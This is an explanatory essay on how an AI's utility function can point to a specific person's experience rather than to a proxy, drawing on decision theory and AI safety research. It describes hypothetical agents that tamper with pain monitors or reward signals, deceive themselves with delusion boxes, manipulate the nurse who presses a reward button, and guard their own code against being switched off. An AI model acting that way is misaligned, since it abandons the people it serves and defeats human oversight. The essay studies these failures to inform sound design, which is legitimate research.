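# How an AI's utility function can refer to a particular person's experiences without that person's source code

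## What it takes for a utility function to refer to a person

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe what an agent wants. A designer can also use one to give an artificial agent a goal, by building the agent to pick whichever action it expects to make the number highest. Some goals are easy to write this way, such as winning at chess, because a program can check the board to see whether it has won. A goal about what a particular person feels is much harder to write down.

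Suppose an AI is meant to keep a woman named Alice from suffering. Its utility function must refer to her suffering, but the people writing it have neither the program her brain runs nor a direct measurement of her pain. They have records, her behaviour, her own reports and instrument readings. Whether a description built from this evidence can replace the missing program is an open question, and no literature is devoted to it. Relevant work comes from decision theory, AI safety research, pain medicine and the study of chatbots, mostly from researchers studying other problems.

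### Expected utility and what an agent cannot see

An agent seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it needs a way to score gambles. The usual one, which Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, in *Expected Utility Maximization*, set out for general readers, is to weigh the utility of each outcome by its probability. For an action *a*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*, *e*) × U(*s*)

Here *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, *e* is the agent's evidence so far, P is the probability of *s* given that evidence and the action, and U is the utility function. If an action leads to an outcome with utility 1 with probability 0.9, and otherwise to an outcome with utility 0, its expected utility is 0.9.

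The probabilities come from the agent's world-model, its internal account of how the world works and what state it is in. The agent updates this model using observations, which are anything that reaches it through its sensors, including what people tell it. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* lays out the standard picture, in which an agent sends actions to its environment and receives observations and a reward, a number whose total the agent tries to maximize. Training by reward is called reinforcement learning.

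A good world-model also contains quantities that no sensor measures directly, which statisticians call latent variables. Another person's pain is one example, because the agent can only infer it from evidence such as a groan or a number on a screen. (People's own world-models have latent variables too, which complicates any attempt to give people what they want.) A utility function that refers to Alice's pain therefore refers to a latent variable. It does this with a pointer, an expression that refers to a thing in the world without describing it in full.

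### Why a designer might want Alice's source code

The alternative to a pointer is a full description. Alice's source code, by analogy with a computer program's, would be a complete description of the computation her mind carries out. A designer who had it could write her into the utility function exactly, and no later confusion over names or faces could make the goal refer to somebody else. The agent might also work out her pain from the code instead of guessing at it from her expression. Wei Dai (2011), in *Where do selfish values come from?*, considers a similar design for an agent that cares about itself, whose utility function contains a sufficiently detailed description of the agent from the start. He adds that humans cannot work this way, since nobody is born with a detailed description of himself in his brain. People still care about particular individuals, which is some reason to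 think that a full description is not the only way to refer to a person.

No one can yet emulate a person's brain in any case. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping the wiring of a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for the imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to check the automated tracing. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, which gives these figures, argues that newer methods could reduce this to about five years and $100 million, and estimates that a human brain running on a computer is a few decades off. The startup Eon Systems claims to have connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with just over 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had not released the link between brain and body, which was the new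 part. Stanford scientists plan to spend five years collecting data for a "digital twin" of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports open questions about whether the project is feasible or useful.

A wiring map also gives a designer less than source code would. Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable* argues that understanding how a brain works takes far more than drawing its connections, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) treats recording and modelling brain activity as fields separate from mapping the brain's wiring. The Asimov Press essay is optimistic about emulation but concedes that nobody understands how the firing of neurons relates to personality and consciousness, a gap that money would not obviously close. So a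 designer who had Alice's complete code might still not know which parts of the computation are the pain.

### Which person, and what is she feeling?

That last difficulty shows that referring to Alice's pain involves two tasks. The utility function has to specify which individual it refers to (identification) and how to determine her experience once the agent has found her (state reading).

Identifying a person and reading her mental state are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the other. Suppose the agent can always identify Alice by her fingerprints, her genome and the continuous path of her body through space. It still cannot tell from these whether she is in pain when she lies still and says nothing. Now suppose instead that the designers have a perfect pain meter that works on any brain. They must still specify whose brain to measure. If the utility function picks out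 "the patient in bed 4", the agent can score well by moving Alice to bed 5 and putting a healthy visitor in her place, because the meter will then accurately measure the visitor's pain instead of Alice's.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss both halves of this problem in *Embedded Agency*, when they consider AI systems that learn what humans want. They ask how such a system could robustly identify "humans" in the world, and warn that merely decent object recognition could lead back to wireheading, in which an agent takes control of the signal that scores it. They add that even if the agent locates value in the right human, it might still prefer to change her, for instance with a drug that makes people want nothing except the drug. They ask for a stable pointer, an indirect reference to what we value that does not encourage the agent to hack the place where the value is stored. Similarly,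 a robust pointer keeps its intended referent when the agent learns more, changes its world-model or optimises hard.

### Treating Alice or fixing the monitor

A small example shows why it matters what a utility function refers to. Alice is in pain, and a bedside monitor shows her pain level. An agent can treat her, which has a 0.9 probability of ending the pain and, if it works, makes the monitor read zero. Or it can tamper with the monitor, which makes it read zero for certain but leaves her pain unchanged. The good outcome has utility 1 and the bad one has utility 0.

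If the utility function scores the monitor, the agent compares 0.9 for treatment with 1 for tampering, so it tampers. If the utility function scores the pain, the agent compares 0.9 for treatment with 0 for tampering, so it treats. Both agents may have the same world-model and agree about every fact, including that a rewired monitor is worthless as evidence. More intelligence would not change the first agent's choice, because it has made no mistake about its goal. It maximizes the monitor's reading, which is a proxy, an observable quantity that the designers used in place of the experience.

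Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give the general form in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They write the observation as O = O(S; Θ), where S is the hidden state of the world and Θ is whatever governs how the observation depends on S. An agent tampers when it pushes that relationship outside its intended range. In one of their examples, a hypothetical self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. They do not discuss patients, but the same notation applies, with treatment acting on S and rewiring the monitor acting on Θ.

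The same structure exists in runnable code. *MONA* (2025) describes a gridworld, based on an earlier one by Stuart Armstrong, in which an agent earns 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a block go in. If the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can collect the reward more than once. The designers included this loophole on purpose, so the example isn't evidence of how often such loopholes occur. It does show that an incentive to block the camera can arise with only two blocks, a camera and an agent that plans a few moves ahead.

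### Her state, the agent's estimate and the agent's later belief

So the utility function should score Alice's pain. Because the agent cannot see that pain, it is easy to confuse her state, which is a fact about her, with the agent's opinion of it. That opinion could be the agent's present expectation, a number it computes from today's evidence when it compares two plans, or its future belief, which is what it will think after it has acted. A sound design scores Alice's state, not the agent's future belief about it, and uses the present expectation to choose between plans.

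JGWeissman (2010), in *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, shows the difference with two programs, each containing a routine that calculates utility from current knowledge. The first program looks for the action after which it expects the routine to return the highest value. The second applies the routine now to the results it expects from each action. If both programs could acquire a false belief that all is well, the first would do so whenever the imagined success scored higher than the real success available. The second would not, because its current calculation doesn't count the false belief as an improvement. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same repair for an agent whose reward comes from a box. An agent told to get high output from the box has a motive to hack it. If the agent instead uses the current box to evaluate the expected outcomes of its plans,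 a plan to hack the box scores badly.

In Alice's room, self-deception takes one more step than tampering. An agent that rewires the monitor and remembers doing so will not believe the zero, so to be fooled it must also lose the memory. The expected scores below include this third option and assume that an agent without the memory believes the monitor.

| Action | If the goal is a zero on the monitor | If the goal is Alice free of pain | If the goal is a later belief that she is free of pain |
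|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tamper and remember | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper and erase the memory | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows agree in the last two columns, and probability theory explains why. As long as an agent will update honestly on everything it has seen and done, the average of its possible future beliefs equals its present belief, so no plan can be expected to raise the one without the other. Scoring future belief goes wrong exactly where some action can spoil the updating, by wiping a log, say, or retraining the world-model. An agent too weak to do such things would look perfectly well designed. (Ring and Orseau gave this temptation a formal setting, the "delusion box", in which an agent controls everything it observes.)

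### Can utility depend on anything but perceptions?

According to an old argument, an agent's utility function can only depend on the agent's own mental states. An agent decides based on what is in its mind, so once its mental state is fixed, the outside world makes no further difference to the decision. It would follow that an agent can only choose between experiences it expects to have. On this view, someone who chooses to die to save others must expect their last few seconds to be very good.

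Peter de Blanc (2009) replies in *The Domain of Your Utility Function* that this argument rests on confusing the mind that imagines a future with the minds in that future. An agent evaluates a plan by imagining several futures, scoring each one, and averaging the scores, weighted by probability. It does all this in its present mind, but it need not score its own mind in each imagined future. It can instead score how many people are alive there, or how many of them have ice cream, and its preferences will still satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility.

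One commenter on the post illustrated the difference with a choice between two pills. Your best friend is dying. One pill will cure him but leave you convinced for life that he died. The other will let him die but leave you convinced that he is well, with occasional pleasant hallucinated conversations. The commenter presumes that most people would pick the first. No survey supports this appeal to intuition, but even one person who sincerely picks the first pill for his friend's sake is enough to cast doubt on the claim that nobody can.

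Another commenter made the more careful objection that an agent must reconstruct the world from its perceptions before it can apply a utility function to it, so any world-based function it can calculate is really a special kind of perception-based one. This is formally correct, since the 0.9 that the agent assigns to treating Alice is a function of its evidence to date. But the special kind includes the function that leads the agent to treat her and excludes the one that leads it to rewire the monitor, which is all a designer needs. The objection does expose a limit, which Everitt and colleagues also note. If the agent's history of observations carries no information about the relevant part of the state, its beliefs won't either. A pointer to Alice's pain can refer to pain that leaves no trace, but it doesn't help the agent find that pain.

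### Telling a pointer from an estimate

In the discussion under Wei Dai's post, one commenter argued that you can't mix another person's actual utility function into your own, only your estimate of it. Another replied that you can mix in a pointer, and that you can see the difference by asking what you would do if you found out your estimate was wrong.

Suppose a doctor supplies a formula that computes Alice's pain from her heart rate, and the designers write it into the utility function. The agent later learns that Alice takes a beta blocker, which keeps her heart rate down even when she is in pain. An agent whose goal is the formula has no reason to respond, because the formula's output is still low. An agent whose goal refers to Alice's pain treats the formula only as evidence, so it discards the formula and looks for a better measure. It would even have given up resources to learn about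 the beta blocker, because knowing about it lets the agent treat her pain.

However, an agent that scores the monitor also passes this test. If it learned that it had misread the display, it would correct its estimate and act on the correction. Its goal refers to the monitor. So the test can show that a goal refers to something beyond the agent's current opinion, but not what that thing is.

The calculations above assumed that the designers had got "Alice's pain" into the utility function. An agent that learns its goal from rewards has to work out what the rewards stand for. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an idealised agent of this kind can never distinguish the reward signal from what it stands for. If people send a large reward to signal that something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that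 sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute this. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a version for general readers in The Conversation, describes a magic box that displays how good the world is and a camera that shows the display to the agent. Past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera's view. A capable agent can find out which one determines its reward by holding a piece of paper in front of the box. The reward matches what the camera sees, so from then on the agent works to control the camera's view. If Alice's monitor replaces the box, her pain drops out of the agent's goal even sooner, because the monitor's display was already one step removed from her. The argument rests on several assumptions that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne call plausible, including that the agent has no strong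 built-in conviction about which number matters, so it does not apply if a designer can install such a conviction.

Abram Demski considers one way to install it in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. The AI first learns a model of the world with no goal except to predict well, and then a classifier is trained on states of that model instead of on raw observations. If the goal is to build a bridge, a plan to play a video of one in front of the camera now fails, because nobody builds a bridge in the model. But people have to label the training examples, and the hypothesis that "a bridge" means "whatever these people labelled as a bridge in these examples" fits the labels at least as well as the intended one. More examples cannot rule it out, because a counterexample would have to be labelled both as a bridge and as not a bridge. For Alice, the rival to "free of pain" would be "in one of the states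 that the nurses recorded as free of pain". Demski tentatively suggests having people judge invented cases, set in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything, and he grants that this requires an AI that can explain its model of the world in terms that people understand.

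## An agent that cares about itself: what a full description of a person settles

An agent that cares only about itself faces these difficulties too. Its utility function has to refer to one individual among many, and "me" is about as hard to write down as "Alice". Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* compares three ways to build such an agent. He thought building a selfish AI would probably be a bad idea, but he wanted to know how selfishness could work because people seem to be at least partly selfish.

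### Three designs for a selfish agent

A perception agent scores only what it perceives. Wei Dai's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of its observations and acts to maximize its expected reward. AIXI needs no description of itself, because the only reward it receives is its own.

A description agent scores the state of the world, using a fixed utility function with a detailed description of the agent written into it.

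A narrowing agent also scores the world, but it begins by caring about everyone. Whenever it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing. If it sees a crack in a ceiling, everyone who has never seen that crack drops out of its utility function. After enough observations, it cares only about itself and any copy that has observed exactly the same things.

The narrowing agent picks out an individual from evidence alone, so it is the closest of these designs to an AI that has only Alice's records. Such an AI could start by caring about everyone and stop caring about each person whose life did not fit the records. Wei Dai does not consider this application, but the problem he finds with the narrowing agent would also apply to it.

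### Counterfactual mugging

He tests the designs with a puzzle from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a being that is perfectly honest and can predict what anyone would do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid $100 on tails. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for the $100. You learn about all this only after the coin has landed tails, so paying now gains you nothing. Before the toss, however, being someone who pays was worth

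0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and being someone who refuses was worth nothing.

An agent is reflectively consistent if it would keep its own design when judging it by its own standards. This matters for safety as well as for puzzles. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski argues that a highly capable AI must start with desirable properties and also have no motive to modify or remove them later.

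According to Wei Dai, the perception agent and the narrowing agent both refuse to pay, so neither is reflectively consistent. He doesn't show his reasoning, but a commenter worked through the case of a simplified AIXI that believes in only two possible worlds, heads and tails, each with probability 0.5. When this agent hears "tails", it lowers the probability of the heads world to zero. Paying would then only lose it $100, so it refuses. Omega predicted the refusal, so the agent would have received nothing on heads either. Before the toss, the same agent would have calculated that a version of itself built to pay would gain $4,950 more on average, and would have rebuilt itself if it could.

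The narrowing agent refuses for a different reason. Wei Dai assumes that it uses a variant of updateless decision theory, which picks the policy that looks best before any observations arrive and then follows it. *Another attempt to explain UDT* explains that learning the coin landed tails makes no difference to such an agent, which still gives both worlds equal weight. But hearing "tails" does change whom the narrowing agent cares about. The version of itself that would collect the $10,000 has seen heads, so the agent no longer cares about that version. Paying now offers it only a 0.5 chance of losing $100, with no possible gain. Before the toss it cared about both versions, so it too would have wanted to keep its values from changing.

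| Agent, after hearing "tails" | Weight it gives to heads | Does the winner on heads count? | Expected value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception agent | 0 | Yes | −$100 |
| Narrowing agent | 0.5 | No | −$50 |
| Description agent | 0.5 | Yes | $4,950 |

Refusing is worth $0 to all three. The description agent pays because its description fits both the person who saw heads and the person who saw tails, and because it follows updateless decision theory. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that causal and evidential decision theory, the two main rival accounts of rational choice, both recommend refusing, so an agent that followed either would refuse whatever description it contained.

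Some readers doubted that the puzzle proves much. One pointed out that AIXI considers programs that generate observations, not coins and worlds, so it is unclear how anyone would explain the puzzle to it, and the programs that model Omega properly might lead it to pay. Another said that the puzzle seems to have no right answer. Wei Dai replied with a case that needs no predictor. Suppose you are about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, an egoist who thinks it is equally likely to become either copy expects 0.5 units from the first choice and 1 from the second, so it wants the chooser to pick the second. But the chooser will also be an egoist, so it will pick the first.

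An AI with this problem could freeze its current values, which would turn it into a description agent. Wei Dai notes that a person might instead decide that the mistake was letting observations change her values, and undo the changes. If she undid all of them, back to before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. He says he doesn't know what to conclude.

One commenter suggested a repair that is more useful for Alice's case. The designers give the AI a fixed goal that it does not fully know, and it learns from its observations whom the goal concerns. The AI then has no reason to freeze its current best guess. The commenter conceded that this is more or less the description agent again. But it does show that Alice's records should narrow the AI's beliefs about who she is without changing its goal.

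### Two Alices running the same code

People are born without the description that a description agent needs, and the genome hardly has room for it. A comment on *The heritability of human values* compares our roughly 25,000 genes with the about 100 trillion synapses in a brain, and much of what those synapses store comes from experiences a newborn has not had. Designers who had Alice's source code would not have this limit. One commenter under Wei Dai's post thought that caring about a particular individual was perfectly compatible with reflective consistency, at least if the agent is not that individual.

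But suppose that Alice's program is running in two rooms. In the first room it receives the signals of a burned hand, and in the second it receives nothing unpleasant, so one Alice is in pain and the other is not. The utility function refers to the person who runs this program, but both Alices run it, and the code can't be used to tell which one the designers meant. They could add "the one in the first room", but that has the same weakness as "the patient in bed 4".

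The code is still useful for working out what state each Alice is in. The agent can do this by running the program, if it knows what signals each room sends and which parts of the computation are the pain. The code is less useful for identifying Alice. In the actual world, where there is only one Alice, her code would identify her, but her fingerprints would too.

Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code*, argues that such agents can optimise different utility functions. He says that an agent optimises a utility function if it pushes the world towards states that the function scores higher. Two copies of an agent that wants to "gain resources" will push the same environment towards different states. Robert Miles, an AI safety communicator, explains in a comment that the code contains a word like "I", which refers to a different agent in each copy. Until someone specifies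 the agent, he argues, what looks like a utility function in the code does not assign numbers to states of the world. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory*, compares such copies to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries.

This dependence on location can be an advantage. A commenter under Wei Dai's post compared "me" to a file offset, a number stored in a computer's memory that marks where some data begins. The number leads to different data if you copy it to another computer, but to the same data if you move the whole computer. An agent can therefore refer to itself without storing a description of itself, because it is always in the same place as the thing it refers to. An AI can refer to Alice this way only if something keeps the two of them together. For example, if its goal is to keep "my patient" comfortable and the hospital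 installs a copy on another ward, the copy will look after somebody else.

### Adding up all the candidates

In the discussion of Skalse's post, a commenter called cousin_it argued that a very smart agent would not stay selfish in this way. Before making any observations, it would replace its utility function with a weighted sum over all the copies:

U(*h*) = Σ *wᵢ* × *u*(*h*, *i*)

Here *h* is a history of the world, *i* ranges over the candidates for "me", *u*(*h*, *i*) is how good the history is if "me" means candidate *i*, and *wᵢ* is the agent's prior probability of being that candidate. The sum contains no "me", so every copy can agree on it. It also solves the problem in Wei Dai's copying example, because an agent that adds up both copies' pleasure will give the other copy two units of pleasure instead of keeping one for itself. Chris van Merwijk objected that an agent may not know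 that it has copies, or may be unable to change its code before it observes anything.

A similar proposal came out of a debate about Bomb, a puzzle that *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* discusses. An agent must take one of two boxes and sees a bomb in the left one. A nearly infallible predictor put the bomb there because it expected the agent to take the right box, which takes a little more effort. Functional decision theory, a relative of updateless decision theory, recommends the left box, even though the agent will burn to death. Its defenders sometimes say that the choice also affects 10²⁴ − 1 other versions of the agent, who find no bomb. The left box is the better choice if you sum over all the versions, but a terrible one if you care only about the version who sees the bomb. One defender, in the discussion of *Functional decision theory not even wrong also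 wrong*, accepts that every decision rule becomes "kind of incoherent" when combined with that sort of selfishness, and says that he isn't selfish in that sense.

The sum makes the agent consistent by removing its special concern for one individual, but an AI that cares about Alice needs that concern. Suppose two patients are both in pain, the AI has one dose of a painkiller, and each patient has a 0.5 probability of being Alice. If the AI's goal refers to Alice, giving the dose to either patient has an expected utility of 0.5, and checking a wristband first raises this to 1. If the goal is a sum over the two patients with fixed weights of 0.5, giving the dose to either still has an expected utility of 0.5, but checking the wristband doesn't raise it, so only the first AI has a reason to check. A sum over everyone who runs Alice's code has a further problem, because a capable agent could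 raise it by running many comfortable copies and leaving the original in pain.

The weights are also hard to justify. *Against Self-Location* (2024) considers an agent that cannot tell which of several subjectively identical observers it is. It cannot favour itself over the others, but the paper argues that it need not therefore maximise the whole group's winnings. The copies might decide to count each other equally, or they might follow an agent imagined by the philosopher David Albert, who cares more about successors with greater mass. On this account, the weights express what the agent cares about, so evidence about the copies cannot determine them.

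### "Alice" and "whoever fits this description"

Philosophers of language met the same difficulty with ordinary names. On an older view, a name is short for a description, so "Gödel" means roughly "the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In lectures he gave in 1970, Saul Kripke imagined that an unknown man called Schmidt had found the proof and Gödel had got hold of the manuscript. People who say "Gödel" would still be talking about Gödel, even if the only thing they believed about him was true of Schmidt instead. Kripke suggested that a name starts referring to a person when someone first gives it to them, and that later speakers inherit the name through a chain leading back to that person. Keith Donnellan had already noticed that people can also use a description to refer to someone it doesn't fit. A party guest who asks about "the man drinking a martini" can be asking about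 the man in front of him even if that man's glass holds water.

Suppose a clerk puts another woman's notes in Alice's file. An AI whose utility function refers to whoever fits the file will start looking after the other woman, and will be right to by its own standards. An AI whose utility function refers to Alice would have a reason to get the file corrected. To build the second AI, the designers need something like Kripke's chain, perhaps "the person whose voice made this recording", and some researchers propose to locate a person through stored data. That phrase is also a description, and it picks out the wrong person if the voice is a nurse's. But false statements in the file don't change whom it picks out.

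In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup. Before anyone knows any chemistry, a person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth have the same things going on in their heads when they say "water", but they refer to different liquids. Similarly, two copies of an AI can both have "my patient" in their code but refer to different people, so a designer who inspects only the code cannot find out whom either copy cares about.

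### How infants manage without a description

A commenter under Wei Dai's post thought that developmental psychology already explains how people come to care about themselves and about particular others. An infant first forms the concept of a person, a being with a body and a mind, and applies it to itself and to others. It also tends to catch the feelings of people it watches, which psychologists call emotional contagion. Through conditioning, it learns concern for itself and for others at different rates. Because it usually feels other people's emotions more weakly than its own, it ends up somewhat selfish.

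This account needs no inborn description, but it explains only how concern arises, not what the concern refers to. A child who learns to comfort his sister because her crying upsets him could also stop the upset by leaving the room, and contagion alone doesn't explain why he should prefer to comfort her. Wei Dai raised a related objection when another commenter said that people are selfish because they feel only their own pleasures and pains. He replied that this was the perception agent again, with the same inconsistencies.

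In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner argues that the genome can't specify a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about her family and rewards her for it. She learns concepts such as death and her family during her life, and they don't form in predictable places in her brain. Turner compares this to programmers who want an AI to value trees but can't say in advance where in the trained network its concept of a tree will be. The genome can specify circuits that respond to the senses, such as a detector for cute faces connected to the retina, because sensory nerve cells are in predictable places.

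A circuit could find the concept of a person by its position only if the concept always formed in the same place relative to simpler visual concepts, and Turner argues that the brains of people born blind organise themselves very differently. A circuit wired to the usual place would miss the concept in them, and they would lose whatever concern for others the circuit was supposed to produce. Turner put the chance that the genome accesses such concepts directly at about 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

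A commenter replied that the genome can reach learned concepts through proxies, as in imprinting. A newly hatched chick has a simple circuit that detects large moving things that stay nearby. These are almost always its parents, so the chick learns to recognise and follow them. If a human or a glider is nearby at the critical time, the chick can attach itself to that instead. Turner answered that imprinting relies on things the chick can see directly, and that he could not think of a proxy that would reliably pick out something as abstract as being cheated. A later critic argued that evolution built bodily control systems such as hunger and fear long before the cortex, and that learned concepts become tied to these systems because the brain learns to predict them. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts.

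Turner's argument rules out one mechanism but doesn't explain how people come to care about each other, which he treats as an open puzzle. Imprinting shows how a crude proxy, applied at the right moment, can attach an animal to a particular individual with no description supplied in advance. But according to the same commenter, a grown chick will follow a sophisticated enough imitation of its parent, so its attachment to one bird has become an attachment to anything that looks and sounds like that bird. Human parents who learned that a perfect double had replaced their child would presumably want their own child back, and neither imprinting nor emotional contagion explains how they can want that.

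## Utility computed from a learned world-model: Hibbard and Oesterheld

Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a way to give an artificial agent goals that depend on more than what it observes. Parents who want their own child back, and not a perfect double, have a goal of this kind. Hibbard was responding to two arguments from 2011 that agents with simpler goals would falsify their own observations or take control of whatever rewards them.

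### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study agents modelled on AIXI. Each agent keeps a history *h* of everything it has done and observed, and starts with a prior ρ that gives every computable environment a probability. Its utility function *u* gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and a weight *w* sets how much each future step counts. The value of a history is

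V(*h*) = *w* × *u*(*h*) + max over *a* of Σ ρ(*o* | *h*, *a*) × V(*h*, *a*, *o*)

The agent looks ahead one step at a time, averages over the observations *o* that might follow each action *a*, and assumes that it will keep choosing the best action.

Ring and Orseau then put a delusion box between the environment and the agent's sensors. The box is a function *d* that turns the observation the environment sends into the one the agent receives. At first it passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent may replace its program at every step. In Alice's room, an agent could program the box to turn every pain reading into zero.

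They ask what four kinds of agent would do with the box. A reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is the reward in its latest observation, programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1. Let P be the probability it assigns to there being a box, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × *r* + (1 − P), because no environment can pay more than 1. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

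P > 1 / (2 − *r*)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the threshold is 0.67, and if it earns 0.9, the threshold is 0.91. An agent that is doing well therefore needs more confidence in the box, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to be that sure. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI may explore because it values future reward and what it learns now could help it earn more later.

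A goal-seeking agent gets utility 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. If three observations are enough to satisfy the goal, but getting them without the box takes ten actions, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores points for correctly predicting its next observation, programs the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict.

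Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It seeks observations that rule out as many candidate environments as possible, and the output of its own program rules out very few. Such an agent would not help Alice much, because it seeks only knowledge and would study her pain without any reason to relieve it.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and support them with "arguments", because they could not prove all of them. They also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the best possible reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. The box already gives it maximum reward, so it only has to protect the program that keeps the box running. In a hospital, such an agent would watch a nurse who might switch it off but ignore Alice.

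Daniel Dewey made the other argument. According to the summary in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Dewey argued that a reinforcement-learning agent will alter its environment to get rewards whether or not it achieves what its designers intended. It can do this without a box. If a nurse presses a reward button whenever Alice seems better, the agent may gain more by controlling the nurse than by treating Alice. Dewey's solution was an agent with a pool of possible utility functions, which learns how much weight to give each.

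### Observation-utility agents

Demski uses the term "observation-utility agent" for an agent that judges plans with its current utility function and so has no motive to hack its scoring system. *Stable Pointers to Value II* says this design solves the "easy problem of wireheading". The agent can be unsure what the true utility function is, as long as it judges its plans by its current uncertainty. The remaining "hard problem" is that someone has to define how much a person likes a plan, and an agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition measures.

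The design also fails if the utility function takes only observations as its input. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent already evaluates its plans with a fixed function, but it still uses the delusion box, because the function gives a manufactured observation the same score as an identical real one. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* describes a version of AIXI whose utility function takes the whole sequence of actions and observations. Including the actions helps, since the function can give a low score to a history in which the agent reprogrammed the box, however good the later observations look. But a designer still has to specify which of the countless possible histories are ones in which Alice is free of pain.

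### Hibbard's two steps

Hibbard has the agent learn a model of its environment from its history and compute utility from that model. He got the idea from his dogs. They were out of sight, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and because he couldn't hear them, he believed that they were resting. Their happiness was one of his motives, and he judged it from his mental model, so he had a reason to avoid delusions that would make that model inaccurate.

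The agent first picks the program that best explains its history:

λ(*h*) = the *q* that maximises P(*h* | *q*) × ρ(*q*)

Here P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that program *q* would have produced the agent's observations, given its actions, and ρ(*q*) is a prior that favours short programs. The chosen program has internal states that the agent never observes directly. Let *z* be one possible history of these states. The utility of the agent's history is then

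*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*_q(*h*, *z*)

where the sum runs over all the possible *z*, and *u*_q scores what happens inside the model.

Suppose the model has one hidden variable for whether Alice is in pain, and the agent scores 1 if she is not and 0 if she is. To use invented numbers, say the agent starts with a probability of 0.3 that she is free of pain. If an untouched monitor then reads zero, that probability might rise to 0.95, giving the history a utility of 0.95. If the history also shows that the agent rewired the monitor, the reading is no longer evidence about her pain, so the utility stays at 0.3 and the agent gains nothing by tampering.

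An agent that uses only the most probable program ignores the alternatives, even when one is almost as probable. If it gives a probability of 0.51 to a model in which Alice is asleep and 0.49 to one in which she is awake, paralysed and in pain, it acts as if she were certainly asleep. An agent that averaged over both models would probably check on her. Hibbard uses a single program because one that includes chance events is enough to describe an unpredictable world. He also concedes that nobody knows an algorithm for finding the best program, so a real agent would have to use one that is merely good.

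### The hidden switch

Hibbard tests the idea on an environment with three switches, *s*, *r* and *v*, each of which is true or false. At every step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. With probability 0.99, *s* becomes true if exactly one of *r* and *v* was true, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01, it takes the opposite value. The agent can see *s* and *v* but not *r*. It can also overwrite what it sees with values of its choice, which gives it a delusion box.

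The agent isn't told any of this and has to learn it during a long training period. After training, it switches to its real utility function, which is 1 when its guess matches "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise. During training it finds that the two visible values usually run through a cycle of seven steps, which two true-or-false variables could not produce on their own. If it overwrites its view for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the right step, so something it can't observe must be storing the count. Hibbard argues that the agent will very probably learn the correct rules, including the existence of *r*.

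The agent can now work out *r* by remembering what *s* was one step earlier. If it starts overwriting its view, it has to rely on the rules alone. It would be certain to guess *r* correctly on the next step, but the probability would be 0.99 on each of the following two steps and 0.98 on the one after that. As the unseen errors accumulate, its chance of being right falls towards one half. The agent doesn't overwrite its view, because doing so would lower its expected utility.

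In a second example, the agent has to predict the value of a visible switch, which is set randomly every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. An agent that keeps watching the switch is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so its average utility is 0.875. An agent that permanently overwrites its view of the switch averages 0.5.

Hibbard says that two examples do not prove that every agent of this type will avoid self-delusion. The examples also differ from nursing because the agent's actions have no effect on the switches, so it scores points for knowing a hidden state, not for improving it. An agent that cares about Alice's pain needs information only if the information might change what it does for her. Hibbard notes that in a world without chance events, an agent that has learned an accurate model puts no extra value on further observation. Similarly,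 an AI that had concluded that nothing it could see would change its treatment of Alice would have no reason to watch her, but also no reason to fake the readings.

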